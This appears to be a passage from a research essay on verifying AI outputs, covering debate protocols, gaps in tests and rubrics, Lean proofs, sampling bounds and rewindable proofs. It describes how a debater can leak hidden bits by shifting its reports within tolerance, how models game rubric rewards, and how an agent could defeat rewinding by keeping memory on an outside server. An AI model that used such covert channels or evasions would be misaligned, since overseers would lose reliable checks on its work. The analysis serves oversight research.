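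UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems, proposes testing GFlowNets, entropy bonuses, KL penalties and diversity games as defences against exploitable search. The institute knew of no earlier work on these questions, and no direct experiments seem to have appeared since. The nearest result is discouraging. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that KL penalties and entropy bonuses made only a marginal difference when reinforcement learning led models to find loopholes in regulations.

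In the discussion of their post, Pfau and Irving described a test of the method. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with security flaws, then train it further with the game. If the rate of flaws soon fell back to its normal level, Pfau and Irving would be fairly confident that the method was useful.

### Choices within the argument

A proof or debate also produces a transcript, and the prover has choices there too. Even a pseudo-deterministic proof fixes only the output. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden note that the prover may still have several successful ways to argue for that output, whereas in an unambiguous proof only one strategy succeeds.

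In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study what a debater could do with this freedom. The debater has a task objective Φ, such as winning the debate, and a latent objective Ψ, which covers any other effect of what it says. It tries to maximise Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight of the latent objective, using only strategies whose expected Φ meets a required level. Holland and colleagues call this task-admissible latent optimisation. For example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe might choose true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe that maintenance was neglected, which the debater was not asked to argue.

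Some information leaks even without such a plan. Suppose the task is to name one faulty bolt on a bridge that has four of them, with three on one side and one on the other. A system that inspects bolts at random until it finds a faulty one will name a northern bolt with probability 3/4 if the north side has three and 1/4 if it has one, so its answer is a clue to which side has more faults. An even random choice prevents favouritism, but it can still reveal facts about the input. A system that inspected one side more often for a secret reason would add a signal of its own, and every bolt it named would still be faulty.

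The paper's theorems are about a debate with cross-examination, designed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues for computations with random steps. In each round, Alice reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1, and Bob may stop the debate to have her report checked. Both estimate the probability from samples, so the protocol must tolerate small errors. Holland and colleagues consider an Alice who uses this tolerance to reveal a hidden bit by shifting all her reports up by a small amount Δ if the bit has one value and down by Δ if it has the other.

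The tolerance depends on a number d, which is larger for computations that are more sensitive to small errors. As long as the shift Δ is below 1/(16d) and Bob is honest, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs yes, so the verdict is almost as reliable as before. The information that the debate reveals about the hidden bit grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed share of the bit.

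The leak is very slow. In the paper's mildest case d is 150, so Δ must be below 1/2,400. A step that should give a 1 half the time would then do so between 49.96% and 50.04% of the time. After about 5.8 million such rounds, an observer who knew what to look for could guess the hidden bit correctly about 98% of the time. All those rounds leak one bit, while a single choice among versions of a report leaks 20. But this Alice can only make small changes to numbers. A debater who argues in words can also choose which facts to mention and in what order, and the theorems do not cover that.

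Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting Bob challenge Alice's last W reports together. Honest errors fall on both sides and mostly cancel out, but a constant shift adds up. With this check, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her reports by 1/(d√W) or more wins at most 1 in 150 debates.

The check catches only deviations that are consistently in the same direction, and Holland and colleagues say that it does not guarantee a transcript free of other information. The verifier also has to do more work, because it must resample all W disputed rounds. If W covered the whole debate, any shift too small for the guarantee to catch would keep Δ²T below 1/d², or 1/22,500 in the mildest case, which would nearly eliminate this particular leak. But the verifier would then have to recheck every step of the computation, which the debate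 was supposed to make unnecessary.

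## Who writes the list of claims, and what does it leave out?

A proof or a debate can start only after somebody has written down a claim to check. An overseer usually has a request and an output, such as "make the login page faster" and 300 changed lines of code, and has to turn them into claims. People who evaluate AI systems mostly do this by running tests on programs, grading answers against lists of criteria, or splitting long answers into separate facts. These methods give credit only for what is on the list, so an output can get full marks and still lack something nobody thought to list.

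### Tests for code

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. "On input 91, the program returns 7 and 13" is a true-or-false claim, and a computer can check it without human judgment.

The benchmark SWE-bench uses tests to grade AI models on real problems from open-source projects. As the research organisation Epoch AI explains, the model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, and writes a change. The benchmark then runs tests that failed on the old code, to check that the problem is gone, and tests that passed on it, to check that the change has not broken anything they cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

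The developers who originally fixed the problem wrote the tests with their own solution in mind. OpenAI points out that such tests can be too strict. If a test requires the words "file not found", it fails a program that prints "no such file". Tests can also be too lenient. They pass a program that goes wrong on an input nobody tried, and they don't measure anything that running the program can't show, such as whether the next developer will understand the code.

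METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how much the tests miss. For its *Research Update* (2025), it gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent could not see the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed them all. METR's researchers read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was good enough for the project to accept without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. METR roughly estimates that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had taken.

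A sample of four is tiny, and METR's own staff made the judgments. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for three projects, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. To see how consistent such decisions are, METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

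Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the original problem, which are faults the tests are meant to catch. The tests rarely failed good changes. Maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found good changes among them for only one problem. People had already screened this version of SWE-bench for overly strict tests, so other benchmarks may fail good changes more often.

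*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about METR's data, restates the gap as a drop in the length of task at which the models succeed half the time, from 50 minutes to 8 when the standard is a maintainer's approval. METR warns against reading its result as a limit on what AI models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their changes after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the study shows that passing every test established little about whether a change was acceptable.

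If "a maintainer would accept this change" defined a language in the strict sense, nearly all of the changes already accepted should have passed again, rather than 68%. The maintainers rated about 85% of those changes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so the disagreement was mostly about details, and a yes-or-no verdict turns such small differences into opposite answers.

### Rubrics

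A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria, each worth a set number of points. The grader adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets and divides by the highest possible total. Because the grader is a person or a language model, rubrics can cover things no test can measure, such as whether an answer explains a risk clearly.

OpenAI published two large examples in 2025. One is HealthBench, which consists of 5,000 conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote 48,562 different criteria, and each usually applies to only one conversation. For example, if a user describes an unconscious neighbour, a criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so harmful content lowers the score.

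The other example, *PaperBench* (2025), tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric is a tree that splits "The agent has reproduced the paper" into claims about each experiment, then splits those again until a grader can mark each one yes or no. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such claims, and the score at each branching point is a weighted average of the scores below it. Researchers who wrote the original papers helped validate the rubrics.

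Language models do the grading in both benchmarks. OpenAI compared their verdicts with those of human experts using the F1 measure, which penalizes both missed and mistaken yeses and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The graders scored about 0.71 on HealthBench and 0.83 on PaperBench. On HealthBench, the model agreed with physicians about whether an answer met a criterion about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. These comparisons test only whether a grader applies the list correctly, so the scores would be the same even if every list lacked its most important criterion.

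Weights create a further problem, because many small merits can outweigh a serious fault. If a rubric has 20 criteria worth one point each, a program that meets 19 of them but deletes its users' files scores 95%. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that prevents this with "blockers", criteria that an output must meet to score any points. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent called Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and tried to include in the criteria everything that would decide whether they accepted a change.

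One of those criteria requires a model's own tests to fail on the old, faulty code, because tests that pass there would not have caught the fault. Another limits which files a change may touch. The benchmark also uses a language model to adapt the reference tests to the function names in each solution, so that a good solution doesn't fail because it uses an unexpected name.

One task shows why running a program isn't enough to check a change to it. The model had to write a function that prints warnings, then use it for every warning in a project. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The result on the screen is the same, so no test of the program's present behaviour could have found the difference. But if a developer later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line will go there.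 Correct use of the function was a blocker, so the model's change scored zero.

Lu and colleagues also describe how the maintainers looked for gaps. Each maintainer played a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to pass with a bad solution, then wrote an unusual but valid solution to see whether the rubric rejected it. Devin looked for further ways to cheat. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which is reasonable for a benchmark that many people will reuse. At that rate, an overseer with ten thousand different changes to review would need 400,000 hours, or about 200 years of full-time work.

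Even 40 hours didn't produce complete lists. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) put more weight on what the company calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that nobody states but a good programmer would infer. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a similar part. A change that fixes only the reported copy does what the user asked but leaves the program broken. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version, although the new tasks are also larger. Closer review often found cases that maintainers had missed in the solutions their projects adopted, and in 80% of the tasks the new reference solution differs from the project's own.

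Unstated requirements also matter outside programming. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

### Splitting an answer into facts

Nobody needs to write a rubric in advance if the claims come from the answer itself. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which uses a language model to split a biography into short statements such as "she was born in Warsaw" and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the idea to other subjects and replaced Wikipedia with Google searches. Its verdicts matched human raters' verdicts for 72% of about 16,000 facts.

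The way an answer is split into claims changes its score, even when the answer and its errors stay the same. For example, the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932, is made of steel and has ten lanes" contains one error if the bridge has eight lanes. Taken as one claim, the sentence is false and scores 0%. Split into its three parts, it scores 67%. A finer split might produce "the bridge opened", "it opened in 1932", "it is made of steel", "it has lanes", "it has more than one lane" and "it has ten lanes", which gives 83%.

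A model can raise its score on metrics like FActScore by adding obvious or repetitive statements, as Jiang and colleagues showed in 2024. They proposed counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat each other. Splitting a text into claims can also introduce errors. "He resigned a year later" is unclear without the sentence before it, and a splitter may fill in the wrong person or year. In 2025 Metropolitansky and Larson proposed Claimify, a method that leaves out a sentence if its meaning is unclear even in context. Hu and colleagues found in the same year that splitting helps fact-checking only when the gain from simpler claims outweighs the errors that splitting adds.

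Someone also has to decide which statements to check. VeriScore, a 2024 method by Song and colleagues, is designed to keep only statements that a search could confirm and to leave out opinions, advice and instructions. This makes sense for measuring factual accuracy, since "you should see a doctor" isn't true or false in the way a stated date is. But advice is often what matters most to the person who asked.

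### Five true claims and a missing warning

Suppose someone writes: "I sprayed vinegar on the mould on my shower tiles this morning, and it's still there. Can I use bleach?" An AI system answers with five claims:

1. Household bleach kills mould on tiles.
2. One part bleach to ten parts water is a common mixture.
3. The water should be cold, because heat breaks bleach down.
4. The mixture needs about ten minutes to work before rinsing.
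5. Bleach can discolour clothes and towels.

All five are true. But vinegar and bleach together release chlorine, a poisonous gas, and the answer doesn't warn the user to rinse off the vinegar first.

All five claims are true, so the answer gets 100%. Because this kind of score rewards short, safe answers, the SAFE paper combines it with a second score that rewards length. If a good answer should contain K facts, an answer with S true and relevant facts gets min(S/K, 1) for length. With P for the share of facts that are true and R for the length score, the final score is 2PR/(P + R). For K = 6, the bleach answer has P = 1 and R = 5/6, which gives 10/11, or about 91%. Adding either the warning or "mould comes back if the tiles stay damp" would raise the score to 100%, because the formula accounts for how many facts are missing but not which ones.

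A rubric can do better if its writer noticed the vinegar. Suppose it gives 10 points for the warning, 3 for how to mix the bleach and 2 for how long to leave it. The answer omits the warning, so it scores 5 out of 15, or 33%. A writer who read the question in a hurry might include only the last two criteria, and the same answer would then score 100%.

An overseer can check that every claim in the answer is true by working through a short list. The claim that nothing important is missing covers everything the answer might have contained, much as "no shorter round trip exists" covers every trip on the map. Proving it may be hopeless, but anyone who knows about chlorine can show in one sentence that a warning is missing. An overseer who checks only claims taken from the answer never receives that objection. The score is the same whether the AI system forgot the warning or left it out on purpose,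 as a system with a second objective might.

HealthBench's physicians did write criteria for such cases, including whether a model asks for missing information before it gives advice. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that models were still unreliable in 2025 at asking for missing information and at handling emergencies. It also reports that worst-case performance was about a third below the average, so a model with a high average score can still give an individual user bad advice.

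### Training on the list

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training. A gap in the list can do more damage there than in grading alone, because training tends to move the model towards any kind of answer that scores well, whether or not it is better.

There is good evidence that training on rubrics can help. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) reported a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over models trained on a single overall grade from a language model. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so part of that gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics. That skill is less likely to explain the much smaller gain, up to 7%, on difficult multiple-choice science questions, because those have fixed answers.

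In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues report that their model learned early in training to raise its score without improving its answers. They added a rubric that penalises answers for opening with a compliment to the user or for praising their own quality. This works for tricks that a person has noticed in the model's outputs. Long lists of warnings would be harder to deal with. If many rubrics give points for mentioning a danger, a model may learn to add 30 warnings to every answer. It would then earn the points for warning about vinegar and bleach, but the user might not read far enough to see that warning. Negative points for irrelevant material would discourage this, provided the grader can recognise what is irrelevant.

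Another remedy is to let the list grow during training. In 2025, Rezaei and colleagues proposed a method that compares answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model, uses a language model to pick out the differences that matter, and turns them into new criteria. The method improved results by up to 8% over training with a fixed rubric. A trick or a warning that appears in only one of the two answers can become a criterion, but the comparison won't reveal a warning that both answers leave out.

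If language models could write good lists on their own, the 40 hours of work per task would no longer be needed. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by a model produced better rewards when the model could see an expert's answer, so the knowledge of what to look for still came partly from people. More recently, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is close to asking them for a list of checks. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although their performance on tasks with automatic checks kept improving exponentially.

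AI systems seem more useful for finding gaps in an existing list than for writing one. While auditing tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, an agent found a security vulnerability in a solution that a project had already adopted, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. People can confirm a specific flaw like this, but when an AI proposes a complete list, they still have to judge whether anything is missing.

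### When only the statement needs human judgment

In mathematics, a computer can do all the work of checking a proof. People or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for this purpose, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the rules. People still have to make sure that the theorem in Lean means what they think it means.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to get through it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists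 checks on all of its 175,187 modules, as well as the definition that states what the proof establishes. That definition fits on one line. In ordinary notation, it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. The excluded even numbers are long-known zeros of ζ. The function has no ordinary value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point too. A reader has to understand such details, and the definition of ζ, to know that the line expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

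The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, which guards against faults in any one of them. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

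It helped a great deal that someone other than the prover had written the statement. A contributor had added it to an earlier version of mathlib years before, "just for fun". *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) also describes a formal statement of the hypothesis, more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit one. By contrast, most requests to an AI system are new, and the system that does the work often also writes the tests or the summary that people use to judge that work.

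Even a short statement can be written incorrectly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The faulty version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement.

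Someone would notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the conditions. The statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the claim that people care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Buzzard reports in his post that for around 38 of 290 theorems with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is meant to prove a 1960 conjecture by Lech, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could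 easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

Longer statements are harder to vet. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, recently took more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib did not yet contain. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that proof establishes, and as of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list.

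Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would have been false, and no proof could have succeeded. But this argument only works for mistakes that make a theorem false, because the proof would still have succeeded if a mistake had made the theorem weaker.

### True, but is it what mathematicians wanted?

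Even if the statement is right and the proof is valid, people can still dispute whether the result is what mathematicians wanted. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, who accept that AI can now solve major open problems. They describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

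For generations the proxy worked well. Anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until a student could learn it from a textbook. The 25 medallists fear that AI companies will produce true statements so quickly that this process breaks down. They object that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. Work that met the criterion "the theorem is true" used to meet most of the other criteria too, so nobody had to write them down. Once a system can meet that criterion without meeting the others, the rubric has to list them as well.

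Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects the medallists' objections to hold up poorly over time. Symbolic calculation, and later computer-assisted proofs, changed what counts as understanding and even as a valid proof. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully. A whole community may have to work out what an AI system's proof means, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily a defect.

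The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise look forward to work that will explain the new ideas in Alpöge's proof. There would be no formal statement to check such an explanation against. Mathematicians could write criteria for it, such as "a graduate student can follow the main idea", but they would have to try the explanation on students to find out whether it meets that criterion. If Nguyen is right that standards of understanding keep changing, they would also have to keep revising the criteria.

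## How many claims must be checked to catch a flaw?

Suppose an overseer has a complete list of claims about an AI system's output but can't afford to check them all. The simplest approach is to check a random sample. If k of the N claims are false, a claim drawn at random is true with probability 1 − k/N, and m independent draws all miss the false claims with probability (1 − k/N)^m. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

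1 − (1 − k/N)^m.

If one claim in 10,000 is false, 100 checks have about a 1% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9999^100). If 5% of the claims are false, 59 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of claims that are false, not on the length of the list. For a 95% chance of catching at least one false claim, it is about 3 divided by that share. When 5% are false, 59 checks work as well for ten million claims as for 10,000. But when a list of 10,000 contains only one false claim, the same chance takes 9,500 checks, even if the overseer never checks a claim twice. Sampling can show with few checks whether a plan is full of errors, but it is a very poor way to find a single fatal one. Checking risky claims more often helps if the overseer knows which ones they are.

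A sample with no false claims can also be weak evidence that the remaining claims are all true. If 100 of the 10,000 claims are false, 59 random checks will find none of them 55% of the time.

### Making one error show up everywhere

Probabilistically checkable proofs, or PCPs, avoid this problem for ordinary computations. According to the PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, every true claim in NP has a proof in a special format that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the claim is false, the verifier has a good chance of rejecting any proof it is given.

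The format spreads each error across many possible checks. Suppose one bit in a 10,000-bit record is wrong. The verifier tosses a coin for each bit to decide whether to include it, then asks whether the included bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. The wrong bit changes the answer whenever it is included, which happens half the time. Seven such questions therefore have a more than 99% chance of catching the error, whereas checking 100 single bits has a 1% chance.

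A proof that listed the result for every possible selection would need 2^10,000 entries. Practical systems use more compact error-correcting codes, which turn any two different records into longer strings that differ in many places. In the construction by Guan and colleagues, the encoded record is only a constant factor longer than the original.

The verifier has the rules that connect the bits, such as "bit 7 is 1 exactly when bits 3 and 5 are both 1", but not the correct bits themselves. It can add up a random selection of rules and check the total. When a program defines the computation, every rule is a simple formula, and the verifier can check the total by reading a few places in the encoded proof. If the record breaks even one rule, the total is wrong half the time. Further checks confirm that the proof correctly encodes some record.

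Now suppose each of the 10,000 steps records a person's answer to whether a certain clause is fair. The rule for a step is "this bit equals the person's answer", and there is no formula for that answer. The encoding still spreads the error, but to check the total for a random selection of steps, the verifier would have to ask the person roughly 5,000 questions.

### When no proof system can help

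*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no other method can always avoid this much checking. The result concerns computations that query a random oracle, which gives an independent random answer to each new query. For any time limit t, some computations of at most t steps have results that a verifier can't confirm with far fewer than t queries of its own, meaning that the number of queries can't grow more slowly than t. This holds even if the prover and verifier talk for many rounds, and even if the proof only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

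Suppose a computation determines whether 10,000 yes-or-no answers include an odd number of yeses. Changing any one answer reverses the result. A dishonest prover can therefore misreport one answer and otherwise act as an honest prover would. A verifier who checks 100 of the answers has about a 1% chance of checking the false one. Otherwise, it can't distinguish the lie from an honest proof. Lying this way takes no more computing power than honesty, so limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help.

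Unlike a random oracle's answers, people's answers to similar questions are related, so a proof system that exploited those relations might need fewer queries. But nobody knows how to write the relations down. The theorem also covers only a single prover, whereas in a debate an honest opponent could point to the altered answer.

Proofs are possible for some other kinds of oracle. Barbara and colleagues mention a construction by Chiesa and Tromer for an oracle that signs its answers. The prover can show valid signatures, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat the queries. This could suit a database whose publisher signs every record. For human judgment, people would first have to give and sign all 10,000 verdicts, which is the work the overseer wanted to avoid.

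### When a few wrong answers don't matter

The odd-or-even computation is so hard to check because a single wrong answer can reverse the result. Chen and colleagues consider ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same even if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. So if the prover reports a false output, more than a share ε of the answers behind it must be false. With an ε of 5%, 59 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding one of these false answers, no matter how many questions the computation involves.

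However, the verifier has to ask the prover for each entry it wants to check, because producing the list of questions and answers itself would mean carrying out the whole computation. If it asks for entry 4,217, a dishonest prover can reply with an easy question and a correct answer, such as "Does clause 1 name both parties? Yes." A person can confirm the answer, but the verifier can't tell whether the computation would have produced that question at that point.

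This is easy to fix if the questions depend only on the input, as when a fixed checklist applies to every clause. Working out question 4,217 then requires no human judgment, so the prover can use an ordinary interactive proof to show that the question is the right one. But later questions often depend on earlier answers. If a person finds clause 12 ambiguous, for example, the next question may be how a court would read it. Chen and colleagues therefore arrange the questions in levels, so that each question depends only on the input and on answers at lower levels. The protocol then works as follows:

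1. The prover sends a checksum, a short summary, of the list of questions and answers at each level.
2. The prover shows that the lists lead to the claimed output. The verifier reads only a few entries and puts the questions in them to the oracle.
3. The prover shows that the sampled questions at the top level follow from the lists below. This requires the verifier to sample some entries from those lists too.
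4. They repeat this level by level. At the lowest level the questions depend only on the input, and an ordinary interactive proof finishes the job.

The checksums are necessary because a single altered answer, such as one about clause 12, can change the next question. Without them, the prover could support its answers with slightly different versions of a lower-level list, each close enough to the true list to pass.

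A simple checksum shows how to prevent this. Suppose the prover could alter at most one answer in a list of yes-or-no answers without a high risk of exposure. The prover sends the number of yeses and the sum of their positions. Any two lists that each differ from the true list in at most one place differ from each other in at most two. If two such lists are different but have the same number of yeses, they must differ in the position of one yes, so their sums differ. Therefore, only one list that differs from the true list in at most one place can match both numbers. Longer checksums do the same when more answers may be wrong.

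With d levels, the verifier needs roughly d/ε queries to the oracle, times a factor that depends on the required confidence. It saves less computing time, because that time also grows with the number of wrong answers the computation can tolerate. This is worthwhile if human time costs much more than computer time.

Chen and colleagues also give a shorter protocol that uses cryptography. The prover computes a short fingerprint that fixes every entry in its list, and later reveals only the entries the verifier requests. The protocol needs 2/ε queries, or 40 if ε is 5%, regardless of the number of levels. A dishonest prover has at most a 50% chance of fooling the verifier in one run, so ten runs reduce the risk to less than one in 1,000. But the guarantee fails if the prover can break the cryptography.

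A separate result works without a robust computation, but only if the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. The prover encodes its questions as a polynomial G and the oracle's answers as a polynomial F, and commits to both. If the prover is honest, F(u) = O(G(u)) at every point u, where O is the oracle. If even one answer is false, the two sides are different polynomials and can agree at only a few points. For example, if their degree is at most a million and there are 10^18 possible points, one random check misses the false answer with probability at most one in a trillion.

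One query is therefore enough. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, so the method could verify computations that consult a database, as long as the verifier can obtain values at the points the extension adds. The method doesn't work for human raters, who have no verdicts to give at those points. Chen and colleagues see it as a first step towards oracles simple enough for a machine-learning model to learn.

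### Rewinding the prover

Overseers of AI systems can save the prover's state and restore it later, which ordinary verifiers can't do. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues used this ability to replace the checksums and fingerprints. In a rewindable interactive proof, the prover computes an encoded record of the whole computation but doesn't send it. The verifier then saves the prover's state and asks for one entry in the record. It restores the saved state before asking for another.

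Each time, the prover answers without knowing what else the verifier has asked, so it can do no better than if it had fixed the whole record in advance. Guan and colleagues show that rewindable proofs can verify exactly the same claims as proofs with several provers who can't communicate.

The record contains every intermediate step and the oracle's answers, so a single proof covers all the levels. The verifier then samples (ln 6)/ε oracle questions, rounded up, or 36 when ε is 5%. One run accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3, and each further run divides that bound by three.

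The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption. Guan and colleagues consider this important because AI systems are testing such assumptions harder than before. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 that, if correct, refute the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the difficulty of SAT, and allow a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

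Rewinding also reduces the prover's computation. In the proof systems that blockchains use, a dishonest prover can keep trying in private until it finds a false proof that passes, so these systems need a large margin of security. A rewindable prover gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees if it fails. On a computation without an oracle, Guan and colleagues' prover was about twice as fast as the prover in a leading system of the kind blockchains use.

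Another test of the protocol used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a weak image classifier that receives only six of the lit pixels in an image and identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. A computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image, each time getting a yes-or-no answer to whether the digit was, for example, a 7, and output the majority answer.

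The number of questions ranged from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million, and the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries throughout. Guan and colleagues set the number of checks so that sampling would miss a false output less than once in two trillion runs. The median ε was about 0.31, for which the sampling formula gives 77 checks.

The verifier saved time only above about seven million questions. With 256 questions, it took about 7,000 times as long as running the computation directly, and with 67 million it took 12% as long. But each query in this test was a table lookup. If each query took a person a minute, the verifier would save time on much smaller computations.

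Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels as it queries in the protocol. A prover becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the MNIST computations did neither. Guan and colleagues also selected 50 images for which the computation was robust, so the experiment doesn't show how common robustness is.

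The guarantee requires that the prover have no memory outside the state the verifier restores. An agent that can write to a file on another server could record what it has already answered, read the file after each rewind, and adjust its new answers based on the earlier questions. A language model without tools is fairly easy to isolate, but an agent with internet access would have to be cut off from outside systems during the proof.

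The protocol usually requires the verifier to read a full description of the computation first. This takes no human judgment and only has to happen once, so it is worthwhile for a procedure used to review thousands of contracts but less so for a single review. The theorem also assumes that each question to the oracle is very short compared with the computation, so it doesn't cover a procedure in which a person must read a long contract for every answer.

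### Which outputs are robust?

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. A task's robustness depends on how the answers combine. Judgments about a whole body of literature are good candidates. Suppose an AI system reports whether most of 1,000 papers support a statistical assumption, and 700 do. To claim the opposite, it would have to falsify its answers about at least 200 papers, and 14 random checks would catch at least one false answer with a probability of at least 95%.

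If only 510 papers support the assumption, falsifying ten answers is enough, and the overseer needs about 300 checks. The same procedure can therefore be robust for one question and fragile for another, and an overseer who doesn't know the true count can't tell which case applies.

For a simple vote, the overseer can require a margin, although it then gets no verdict when the vote is close. It could accept "most papers support this" only if the prover's list shows at least 600 in favour. If the true number is 500 or fewer, the prover must falsify at least 100 answers, and 29 checks will find at least one of them with a probability of at least 95%.

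The debate protocol in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on a similar assumption, called stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities fed into the computation hardly affect its result. If stability fails, the protocol returns no answer rather than a false one, though it becomes useless if this happens often. A robustness failure in the single-prover protocols is more dangerous, because the verifier may then accept a false output.

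Many important outputs are not robust, because a single false answer can reverse the verdict, as with the plan that depends on 500 claims. A program with 10,000 safe functions and one security hole is unsafe, and one bad clause can ruin a contract. With 10,000 claims, ε must be below 1/10,000, so a verifier that needs about 1/ε queries might as well check every claim.

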